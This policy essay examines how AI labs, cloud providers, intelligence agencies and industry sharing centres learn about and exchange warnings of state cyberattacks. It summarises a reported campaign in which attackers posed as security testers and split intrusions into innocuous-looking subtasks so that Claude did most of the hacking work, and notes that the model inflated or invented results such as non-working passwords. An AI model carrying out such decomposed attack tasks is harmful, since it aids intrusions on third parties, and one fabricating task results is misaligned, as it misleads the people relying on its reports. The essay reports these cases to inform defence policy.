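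Governments often depend on firms to learn about attacks. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) points out that most intrusions happen on private networks, where the government can see little unless companies tell it what they find. It also says that in 2000 an information-sharing body for banks knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government did. When an attack is under way inside an American company's cloud, that company may well know more about it than anyone else.

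But even Microsoft needed the government's help. The FBI supplied details about the attackers. The authorities also used a legal order to get a copy of a server the attackers had rented from an American firm, which led the State Department to another compromised account. A provider loses sight of an attacker who moves to a competitor's cloud or to servers the victim runs itself. Intelligence agencies that spy on the attackers may learn of an operation before it leaves a trace in anyone's logs. The largest providers can therefore plausibly know as much as governments about attacks that have reached their own machines, but not about the methods a state is keeping in reserve.

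A customer doesn't automatically learn what its provider knows, either. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department that the intruders had entered its mailboxes on 21 June 2023, but logs Microsoft later supplied showed them there on 6 June. Microsoft had used internal records to work out what happened and gave the department only some of them. It also couldn't provide the more detailed mailbox logs for past weeks, because it hadn't kept them for customers without the premium licence. A lab that rents computers from a cloud provider could face the same problem, so it would help to agree on which logs it will get before signing the contract.

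### What AI labs see

AI labs have an unusual view of some attackers, who use the labs' own models. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found people using Claude, its AI model, to break into other organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and told the authorities and affected organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

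The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built a system that split each attack into small tasks, none of which looked harmful by itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Most of the tools were free and publicly available. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

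A victim usually has to reconstruct an attack from the traces left on its machines. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions and Claude's replies, so it learned how they divided the labour and where they struggled. Jacob Klein, who runs the company's threat-intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that without Claude the operation would have needed about ten people. He said that people had built the system, which was the hardest part.

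Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group and that no government agency had publicly confirmed its conclusion. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited the company for going public but wanted to know how often the model failed and how often people had to step in.

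Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to companies and research labs with which it had sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the public. He also described some of the evidence against China. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anyone can fake office hours, so the overlap with earlier hackers is better evidence, but outsiders couldn't check it.

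Beaumont's complaint about indicators is fair, but the indicators would have gone out of date quickly. Easterly's complaint matters more because she was asking for details of the method. If the individual techniques were ordinary, as both Beaumont and Anthropic thought, the new knowledge was about how the attackers combined them and how fast they could work, and defenders needed more detail on both.

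Anthropic has since become more open. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company's September 2026 report includes indicators, unlike similar reporting from OpenAI. The report covers the Russian group that rebuilt its software automatically. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The spies had targeted more than 20 organisations, partly by compromising companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had described the hotel attacks two months earlier, but Anthropic could add details of the attackers' internal work, including days spent taking apart stolen drone software.

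Such cases also help a lab improve its safeguards. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated checks and its investigators, then used what it learned to update the classifiers used to detect the most dangerous users.

Labs learn more from all this about attacks on other people than about attacks on labs. A lab has only its own network to learn from, while Microsoft can learn from an intrusion into any of its customers. Labs also miss attackers who use another company's model or run one on their own computers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would probably have built something in-house, and she wondered whether GTG-1002 had wanted Anthropic to catch it. She was speculating, but the state actors who care most about secrecy are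 probably the least likely to appear in a lab's records.

### Data-centre builders and smaller providers

A company that builds a data centre and hands it over to an operator has no logs from it afterwards. If someone tampered with the cooling equipment before delivery, the builder would probably learn of it only if the operator found the problem and reported it. The operator may miss it too, because such equipment rarely runs security software.

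Smaller companies that rent out computing power have logs but may not have anyone to read them. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that analysis like that behind Big Yellow Taxi would be difficult for a small organisation. A smaller company also has fewer customers to compare, so it is more likely to see a single strange event than a pattern. A lab that moves work from one of the largest clouds to a small provider may get newer chips or a better price, but it will probably lose some of the warning it got from attacks on the large provider's other customers.

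### Buying threat intelligence

Firms that see few attacks themselves can buy information from threat-intelligence vendors. These vendors sell lists of indicators that a customer's security systems can read automatically, and written reports on particular groups and their methods. They get this information from their clients' networks and their own research, and they usually vet customers so that attackers can't subscribe and learn what the vendor has spotted.

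*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) made the first independent comparison of the expensive threat-intelligence services, which cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The vendors' licences forbid customers to share the data, so one researcher became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders. Together, the vendors had supplied 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators between 2013 and 2018.

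The two sets had little in common. LARGnet's *The added value of threat intelligence* quotes the overall result that 13 per cent of the first vendor's indicators appeared in the second vendor's set, and 1.3 per cent of the second's appeared in the first's. The second set was therefore about ten times as large. Even for 22 groups that both vendors said they tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4 per cent, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator appeared in both sets, the slower vendor listed it about a month later on average.

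Such a small overlap suggests that each vendor was missing a lot. Suppose two vendors search independently and at random for a group's servers. Each finds 1,000, and 40 are on both lists. Since the second vendor found 4 per cent of the servers on the first vendor's list, it probably found about 4 per cent of all of them, so the group has around 25,000. Real vendors don't search at random, because they have different customers in different countries. This reduces the overlap, so their coverage may be better than the overlap suggests.

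The comparison also covered indicators, not methods, so two vendors could list completely different internet addresses and still describe the same way of getting in. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence and found them more worried about wasting their analysts' time than about missing threats. The professionals also used the intelligence to understand the threats they faced and to inform business decisions, and a good report may be more useful for these purposes than a long list of indicators.

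The data are at least eight years old, and later studies have looked at other sources. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, followed a volunteer community of more than 4,000 members and found that it mostly collected information the industry already had. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) tested the free public reports of leading vendors. These reports provided 29.6 percentage points of coverage when the researchers picked them first. US government alerts, the best of the other sources that defenders use, provided 27.8 per cent without the vendor reports.

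The 2026 study used no paid feeds. It argues that paid feeds would add little because the 2020 results showed little overlap between them, but small overlap seems to suggest the opposite. If two feeds hardly overlap, a customer who buys the second gets mostly new information, though the customer may not need it.

Vendors' claims don't settle the question. SecurityBrief US reports that Google tested a new service for finding threats on the dark web and put its accuracy at 98 per cent, but gave little detail about the tests. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* quotes Bouwman as saying that buyers in this market, unlike sellers, don't know what is being sold.

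Vendors also have less to offer AI labs than other customers, because they learn mostly from attacks on their clients and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A vendor may know a great deal about how a Chinese group breaks into telephone companies and almost nothing about how it would try to steal model weights. The labs can still use what the vendor knows about attacks on passwords, suppliers and network equipment, which other companies also have.

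### Hiring people who used to do it

A firm can also hire people who have worked in or close to intelligence services. David Agranovich was director for Russia at the US National Security Council, then founded the team at Meta that disrupts hostile operations, and now works at Google on security against adversaries. Someone with that background probably knows more about what Russia wants and how it organises its operations than about how its software works, which a former government hacker would know better.

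American officials who receive a security clearance sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information, and disclosing it without authority can be a crime. A former officer can advise a lab to inspect its cooling equipment, but can't reveal that a particular foreign service has tampered with a particular make of pump if they know this only from a secret report. Even unusually specific advice could reveal the secret.

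The lab therefore gets a former intelligence officer's advice without the evidence behind it, and its managers may struggle to tell a warning based on secret knowledge from a personal hunch. That is awkward if the advice is to replace every pump in a building. It matters much less when staff must decide whether to spend a weekend investigating a new alarm. State Department staff made that decision correctly in June 2023, and a former intelligence officer can help a lab do the same without disclosing anything secret.

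## How governments pass secret knowledge to firms

A former intelligence officer can't tell a lab what a secret report contained, but the agency that produced the report can choose to. Suppose an American agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign service has tampered with one make of cooling pump, and several AI labs use that pump in their data centres. Before any lab can replace the pump, several officials have to agree to share the information, and most of their jobs have little to do with protecting labs.

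### From an intercepted message to a new pump

The agency that collected the message decides how secret it is and who may see it. Other agencies that receive the report, including officials whose job is to warn companies, generally need the collecting agency's permission to pass it on, even if they rewrite it. When analysts at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, turn part of a secret report into a new indicator, they give the indicator the same classification as the report, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at DHS, CISA's parent department.

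If the agency agrees, someone has to sanitise the report by writing a version that leaves out whatever would reveal the source. The analyst might drop the date and wording of the message and the name of the official who sent it, but keep the make of pump. Agencies often put the sanitised version at the bottom of a secret report, below a "tear line", so that readers can pass on that part alone. One US Treasury office rewrites intelligence about threats to banks at an unclassified level, and the department's intelligence staff check the result before banks receive it, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), an audit of seven departments and agencies covering 2023 and 2024.

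Treasury staff told the auditors that intelligence from other agencies usually arrived in classified form, which made it much harder to use, and that declassified versions often lacked context. A lab might, for example, receive a notice to inspect its cooling equipment for signs of tampering. If the notice omits the make of pump and the reason for the warning, a busy manager will probably file it without acting on it. The Treasury's security operations centre also said that information from CISA had reached it several weeks or months after the attackers were active.

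The agency also has to choose whom to tell. A public advisory reaches everyone who owns the pump, including small data-centre operators the agency doesn't know about, but it also reaches the foreign intelligence service. In a classified briefing, officials can tell a few people with security clearances much more, but those people have to meet in a secure room and usually can't take anything away. The FBI sometimes gives people at a company short-term access after an abbreviated background check, which helps if a lab needs the information quickly.

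After a briefing, the lab's security chief knows about the pump but can't explain the problem to most colleagues. If the secret is an internet address, the chief can't type it into a detection rule, because the lab's monitoring systems are unclassified. The Commerce and Justice departments also had no way to move indicators from classified sources to the unclassified systems where they were needed. If the secret is about a pump, the chief has to persuade a purchasing team to drop a cheap, reliable product without saying why. If the lab cancels only that make, an engineer or the supplier may guess the reason.

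Britain had a similar problem in the Second World War, when it read enemy messages about supply convoys in the Mediterranean. It often sent an aircraft over a convoy before attacking, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. A security chief can do something comparable by ordering an inspection of all cooling equipment or setting a new standard that the suspect pump would fail. This costs more than replacing one product, but it looks ordinary. It would also help if the agency and the firm agreed before the end of the briefing on a sentence the chief could repeat to colleagues.

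### The case for withholding

Intelligence agencies have three main reasons not to share what they know about attack methods. Sharing may expose a source, alert the adversary, or spoil a method the agency uses itself.

If only three foreign officials knew about the pump, their service can use a warning about it to narrow the search for the leak. A human source may die, or the service may stop using an intercepted channel. Sanitising the warning can't always prevent this, because sometimes the fact alone reveals the source. The danger is smaller when the agency could have learned the fact in other ways. Once a data-centre operator has found an altered pump, for example, the agency can issue a warning and credit the operator. It can even arrange such a discovery by quietly suggesting that a trusted operator open up its pumps.

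The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people told. If each firm has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret, telling five firms carries about a 10 per cent chance of a leak, and telling twenty about 33 per cent. AI labs are probably riskier than most recipients, since foreign intelligence services have good reason to have infiltrated them already. If the Harris brothers are right that China has penetrated every leading American lab, whatever an agency tells one of these labs may reach China. The labs with the worst security are therefore the least safe to tell, even though they need the intelligence most. An agency can reduce the risk by briefing two or three people in person instead of sending a document, or by telling the lab what to do without saying why.

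Adversaries who learn of a warning may switch to a method that the agency can't see, but a quiet warning to a few firms is much less likely to alert them than a public one. Withholding a warning for this reason makes sense only if watching the attack is worth more than stopping it. That may be true when the victim is a ministry with little worth stealing, but it is much less likely to be true of a lab, which can't get its model weights back once a thief has copied them. Exposure also doesn't always drive an attacker away. In May 2023, Microsoft and CISA publicly described Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that prepared for attacks on American infrastructure, and the group has remained active since.

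The third reason gives an agency an interest in leaving labs vulnerable. If American intelligence can tamper with a make of pump used in both American and foreign data centres, advice that protects American labs may also reach the foreign ones. The United States has a formal "equities" process in which agencies argue about whether to tell a manufacturer about a technical flaw, but it doesn't cover other methods, such as a way of recruiting engineers. An agency can often help a lab without revealing the method, for example by advising it to inspect every pump on delivery, which protects against many kinds of tampering. And since America's labs are ahead of China's, a method that works against AI data centres probably threatens the United States more than it helps it. The balance could be different if the agency mainly uses the method against foreign military sites.

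Together these reasons justify secrecy about sources and about a few methods that very few people know, but not withholding the protective advice that follows from a secret. The people who decide what to share suffer the consequences of losing a source but not those of a stolen model, so they are likely to withhold too much.

### What survives sanitising

Sanitising works well when a firm can use information without knowing how the government got it. An attacker's internet address is one example, since it could have come from any victim. But addresses are near the bottom of the pyramid of pain because attackers can easily change them, so the firm gains little.

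CISA's experience suggests that classified indicators are rarely worth the expense. It used to run a programme that gave classified threat data to selected information technology firms, which processed it and passed on unclassified versions, according to E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*. In December 2023 CISA shut down this programme and a system that used classified data to protect federal networks. It had concluded that the indicators' successes did not justify the spending on technology and staff.

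Governments can share protective advice with firms much more easily. The FBI sends teams to organisations that have been attacked and publishes advice based on some of what they learn. In several cases this advice has covered zero-days. Governments can also share general descriptions of an attack method once several victims have seen it.

Intelligence agencies find it hard to share some secrets in unclassified form, such as a particular foreign service's plan to attack a particular lab, or the name of an employee the service has recruited. So few people know these things that any version specific enough to help the lab also points to the source. The agency then has to give a classified briefing or ask the FBI to deal with the employee.

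An agency can share its judgment of a state's overall capability without sharing the evidence. For example, it can tell labs to plan for an attacker who can alter equipment before delivery. But a lab's managers may want to see the evidence before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a different building. Some of those managers would need security clearances to see it.

### Why clearances suit labs badly

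A government agency or an approved contractor must sponsor anyone who applies for an American security clearance, stating that they need access to secrets for their work. Applicants, who normally have to be US citizens, then fill in a long questionnaire about their past, money and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to trust the applicant. Even people with a clearance may see a particular secret only if their job requires it.

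A company that wants to hold classified documents or do classified work on its premises also needs a facility clearance. It too needs a sponsor, usually through a government contract. Officials examine whether foreign owners could influence it, and its senior managers need clearances. To keep classified documents, it also needs approved storage.

Sharing secrets only with people who hold security clearances suits a company that builds submarines, where most of the work is secret and most of the staff are citizens. An AI lab hires researchers from all over the world, and most of its work has nothing to do with government secrets. The few employees with clearances may work on sales to government agencies, while the engineer who designs the next computing cluster has none. Even if that engineer is cleared, a boss who is a foreign citizen may have to approve changes without knowing the reason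 for them.

The total number of clearances is less of an obstacle. At the end of 2024, CISA's programmes accounted for 1,991 active clearances at private firms, including 396 it granted that year. The FBI authorised 12 in 2023 and began another 19 in 2024, seven of which were still unfinished. If each lab needs only ten cleared staff, perhaps those who design buildings, check suppliers, vet applicants and write detection rules, CISA could cover 39 labs with as many clearances as it granted in 2024.

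People with clearances may hear less than they expect. CISA shared no classified indicators with anybody in 2024. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General also found that the Defense and Treasury departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shared none with private firms in 2023 or 2024, although parts of the Justice Department did. The inspector general's audit didn't count briefings about attack methods, which cleared staff could still attend. But a lab should ask what the government plans to tell it before spending a year getting clearances.

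Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on government secrecy, wants labs to work much more like the submarine builder. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he proposed federal vetting and clearances for people who work on the most dangerous models, and state secrecy for the models and the methods behind them. This would solve the problem of the uncleared boss, but it would probably drive many foreign researchers out of the lab. *AI Security Priorities* preferred vetting adapted to AI work. For instance, the government could check a job applicant against its secret records and tell the lab only whether it had a concern, so the lab would benefit from the intelligence without anyone there having to see it.

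### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. Agencies and companies connect their systems to it to exchange unclassified indicators in machine-readable form. Keeping firms interested has been hard, even though none of the information is secret.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
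| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the changes in the last column. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators withdrew. Auditors quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, said the agency had "unspecified security concerns". In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on data from its customers. That year it supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the collection for federal agencies. If the platform leaves, the total will probably collapse again.

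The service cost about $1 million a month, or about $11 per indicator in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. This drop doesn't mean the service became ten times better value, because cost per indicator doesn't measure quality. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA made limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing. In the later audits, the Commerce Department complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. CISA now scores each indicator so that participants can filter them.

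Only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded. They said the service was useful, but they were probably the more enthusiastic ones. The auditors also criticised CISA for not trying hard enough to recruit new members. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, was more positive about the 2015 law behind the service and concluded that it had improved the sharing of threat information. GAO noted that CISA planned to make it easier to declassify and release indicators held in secret systems.

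An AI lab would learn little about state methods from this service. It was never meant to carry secrets, and it mostly delivers indicators.

### Sending the data to the people with the secrets

In the American electricity industry, the process starts with data from the firms. Utilities in the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) install devices at the edge of their networks that collect data about possible threats. Analysts at the Energy Department's national laboratories examine the data with the help of government intelligence and report back. The utilities in the programme serve more than 90 per cent of US electricity customers. Other utilities get some of the results through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), the industry body that manages CRISP.

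This avoids much of the sanitising problem, because the analysts can compare a utility's data with a secret list and tell the utility about any match without revealing the rest of the list.

The best example of CRISP's value is its warning to utilities about Volt Typhoon. Michael Ball, who runs the E-ISAC, told Congress that these warnings began in October 2022, seven months before the public heard of the group (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*). That is long enough to change passwords, replace old routers and search for intruders, but the group had already been active since mid-2021. Ball was also asking Congress to fund the programme, and he didn't explain whether secret intelligence or pooled data from many utilities had revealed the group. Either source would be useful to AI labs, but only a warning based on secret intelligence would be an example of passing on secret knowledge.

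Ball said that utilities receive both classified and unclassified threat information through CRISP, but the auditors found that the Energy Department shared no classified indicators in 2023 or 2024. Both may be true if the classified information consists of briefings. The department has also set up an Energy Threat Analysis Center, where utilities and agencies meet in classified and unclassified settings. The utilities explain their equipment to the intelligence agencies there, which helps the agencies recognise threats to it.

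In Britain, the same organisation collects intelligence and warns firms about threats. The National Cyber Security Centre, founded in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. British organisations can register their internet addresses with the centre's free Early Warning service, which checks them against threat data sources, some of them unavailable elsewhere, and alerts the organisations to any match. Under another scheme, Industry 100, companies lend staff to the centre part-time. The staff have security clearances, so they can work with the centre's analysts and return to their employers better able to judge what to look for.

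The British arrangement removes one of the handovers that slow warnings in the United States, where the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts messages and CISA deals with most companies. But GCHQ also attacks foreign systems, so it still faces a conflict between protecting a firm and keeping a method secret. Access to intelligence also doesn't replace a cloud provider's own records, as the Storm-0558 case showed when the centre searched devices and found nothing.

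A CRISP for AI labs would have to be narrower than the one for electricity. A lab's network carries its research and its customers' conversations, and many customers would object if a copy went to people who work with American intelligence. The lab could start by sharing traffic from the network that controls its power and cooling equipment, which carries no conversations and which hardly anyone watches for intruders.

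### What the US government has offered labs

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI directed agencies to give AI developers the cybersecurity and counterintelligence information they need to protect their inventions. It also made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority for intelligence collection. President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

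The new memorandum gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint research, better security at data centres and red teaming. The list is longer than Biden's, and several items would help a lab that couldn't make much use of a secret report. But officials could comply without sharing any intelligence. The memorandum also doesn't require them to publish anything about the partnerships, so outsiders can't easily tell what the partnerships have done.

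It also changed the stated priority for collection, so the director of national intelligence now has to focus on foreign AI technology, its uses and its governance where these threaten the United States. Officials will learn more from this about what Chinese labs are building than about how Chinese spies get into American labs. A classified annex may cover espionage in more detail.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the memorandum directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. In the memorandum, this phrase refers to giving national security staff access to the companies' models. The paragraph on protecting the labs names the NSA but not the FBI, which is responsible for catching foreign spies inside the United States. As Arnold argued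 in 2025, an NSA programme for labs would depend on the FBI's counterintelligence division. The FBI is probably more useful than the NSA for candidate placement.

The NSA is supposed to work through its AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023 to help protect AI systems and advise the companies that make them. The memorandum suggests that labs could get technical support like that given to defence contractors, which receive free NSA services such as a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites. Such a filter can use secret knowledge to protect a firm without anyone there knowing which sites it blocks.

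A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the center write an "AI Security Playbook" covering threats to highly sensitive AI systems, ways to detect them, physical and computer security, and emergency plans. NSPM-11 also orders baseline security practices, but only for national security agencies. A playbook would be more useful to labs if the NSA used its secret knowledge to write the requirements, for example by telling builders how far to keep computers from an outer wall, than if it collected advice that RAND and others have already published. Companies could follow such requirements without clearances.

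CISA has become less able to help, having lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. Getting sanitised reports to firms takes people who know whom to call at a lab, answer questions and find out whether the warning made sense. CISA was already neglecting some of this work before the cuts, according to its auditors. The NSA knows more about foreign intelligence services, but it can't quickly replace the relationships with companies that CISA spent years building.

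### Proposals for a fusion centre

A fusion centre is an office where analysts from several organisations work together on information that each would otherwise keep to itself. The United States set up many of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for one to deal with threats from AI.

Rebecca Hersman is concerned mainly with the misuse of AI models, including by state actors, and less with their theft. She argues that companies and agencies already have ways to share information about ordinary cyberattacks, at least at the unclassified level, but no comparable arrangements for AI and biological weapons. The government keeps what it knows about hostile actors' efforts in such areas highly classified. She expects models to pass dangerous thresholds in biology soon and wants the arrangements in place first.

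Other organisations have made similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". In *AI Integrity*, its researchers Banerjee and Aarne (2026) also recommended an information-sharing centre for labs and national security agencies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for giving developers national security intelligence. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among all the measures they considered.

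The cooling pump is a good reason to have a centre of this kind, because the agency and the labs each have half of the information they need. If the labs gave their equipment lists to a small team of cleared analysts, the team could find the match in minutes and warn only the labs concerned.

The centre would also create new problems. A database of the equipment in every American AI data centre would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, and Chinese-linked hackers have recently been suspected of entering several government systems. The centre would need to split up the equipment lists or let each lab run the comparison itself. The larger obstacle is that it wouldn't automatically have the right to release what other agencies had collected. Unless those agencies let its staff sanitise their reports, it would have to wait for the same permissions as everyone else. If it sent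 labs little of interest, they would probably stop participating, as most members of Automated Indicator Sharing did.

A small centre would be worth having if it had the authority to release sanitised warnings within a day or two. Without that authority, even a large centre would mostly add to the meetings that officials and companies attend.

### Adviser, examiner and source of pressure

A sanitised warning omits the evidence behind it, so a lab has to judge it partly by who sent it. Relations between the US government and Anthropic were poor before the June memorandum. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop dealing with the company, and the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk", a term usually reserved for foreign threats. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push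 Across National Security Agencies* reports that Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and disputed the decision. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman described the episode as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went, without agreed facts. Taking the models down may have been reasonable if officials had intelligence that a foreign state was about to exploit the jailbreak, but Anthropic could hardly judge that without seeing some of the intelligence.

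Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out using the order to require licences. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the order has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of their hacking ability. The government evidently had other ways to stop a release, so a lab deciding how openly to talk to the NSA would be unwise to rely on the testing being voluntary.

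NSPM-11 gives labs another reason for caution. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including that no supplier should be able to block the government's use of an AI system that national security staff depend on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the permitted grounds. The exception is sensible, but it suggests that a company could lose access to warnings over an unrelated dispute, even though a foreign spy inside the lab would be just as dangerous.

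In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realised and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but cited no named officials.

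The NSA advises labs on security, assesses their models and helps decide when they can release them. It also breaks codes, so it has its own interest in the labs' mathematical discoveries. A lab that admits to a serious weakness to get help may give the agency a reason to delay its next model. The electricity industry has tried to avoid this conflict. The E-ISAC belongs to the organisation that enforces security standards on utilities, but it is kept separate from the enforcement staff so that utilities can report problems without inviting penalties. The NSA has no publicly known equivalent to this separation.

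One advantage of letting the agency that advises labs also delay their releases is that it can insist on security repairs instead of only recommending them. That power could have helped at OpenAI, which reportedly left known security flaws unfixed for months.

Labs have also kept talking to the government. They told the NSA about their encryption results months before the public heard of them, and according to VandeHei, all three companies welcomed the guidance the agency published in December. But those results were successes, and it is harder for a lab to admit that a foreign intelligence service has been in its network for a year. Its lawyers may well want to know in advance what the NSA will do with that information.

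## How competing firms share what they find

A lab that is reluctant to tell the NSA about a break-in could tell other labs instead. The other labs face the same intruders and have no power over its next release. But they also compete for its customers, so the labs need rules for these conversations, and usually an intermediary.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses the same method against several firms, and each firm has a 5 per cent chance of catching it. If five firms share everything they find, all of them learn of the method when any one catches it. The chance that all five miss it is 77 per cent (0.95⁵), so sharing raises each firm's chance of learning about it from 5 to 23 per cent. With twenty firms, that chance rises to 64 per cent, even though no firm has become better at detection.

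This calculation assumes that the firms' chances are independent, but they aren't, because firms buy the same security software and neglect the same equipment, such as network devices that hardly anyone monitors. Suppose half of the service's methods run through equipment that no firm watches, and each firm has a 10 per cent chance of catching each of the other methods. One firm still catches 5 per cent of the methods overall, but five firms together catch only 20 per cent and twenty catch 44 per cent. Adding more firms could not raise the figure above 50 per cent.

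Sharing findings helps least against the methods a lab has most reason to fear. If an intelligence service uses a method against only one lab, only that lab has a chance to catch it, and no lab can catch a method the service is holding in reserve. Speed also matters, because a warning that arrives after intruders have copied one lab's model weights can protect only the labs they haven't yet reached.

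Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a group of twenty would have to include cloud providers, chip designers and data-centre operators. This helps because a cloud provider and the lab that rents its machines keep different records, so they are less likely to miss the same things.

### From one firm's report to a general alert

In many industries, competing firms share what they find through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes ISACs as central hubs for the owners and operators of essential services such as water, finance and health care.

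A member that finds something odd reports it to the centre's analysts, often on condition that they keep its name out of any alert. The analysts compare the report with others they have received, remove details that would identify the victim and add advice on what to look for. They then label the alert with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely readers may share it. Red alerts stay with the people who received them, amber alerts may go to their organisation and any clients who need them, green alerts to the wider community, and clear alerts to anyone. Other members search their own records and report back. A second sighting can be more useful than the first because it shows that the attacker is targeting the whole industry.

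ISACs can work quickly, but a lab needs one whose members face the same attacks. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises a government warning about Chinese companies copying American AI models. WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, published the summary, labelled "clear", on 10 September 2026, two days after the agencies released the warning. Few water utilities have such a model to protect, so the alert was probably of little use to them.

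The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the labs have to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded this non-profit in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities. The Forum has far fewer members than a typical ISAC, so they can discuss problems that only frontier labs have, but they learn less from pooling their findings.

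Labs can also share what they find with the government. In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary AI playbook on how companies, agencies and foreign partners can exchange information about AI security (CISA, 2025). The playbook helps only if CISA staff respond. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said that staff cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. The agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did.

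A newer government clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, collects reports of software flaws that AI models have found. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it jointly to check the reports, remove duplicates and get the flaws fixed faster. This should protect labs against anyone who would have used those flaws, but labs won't learn from it how a particular foreign service works.

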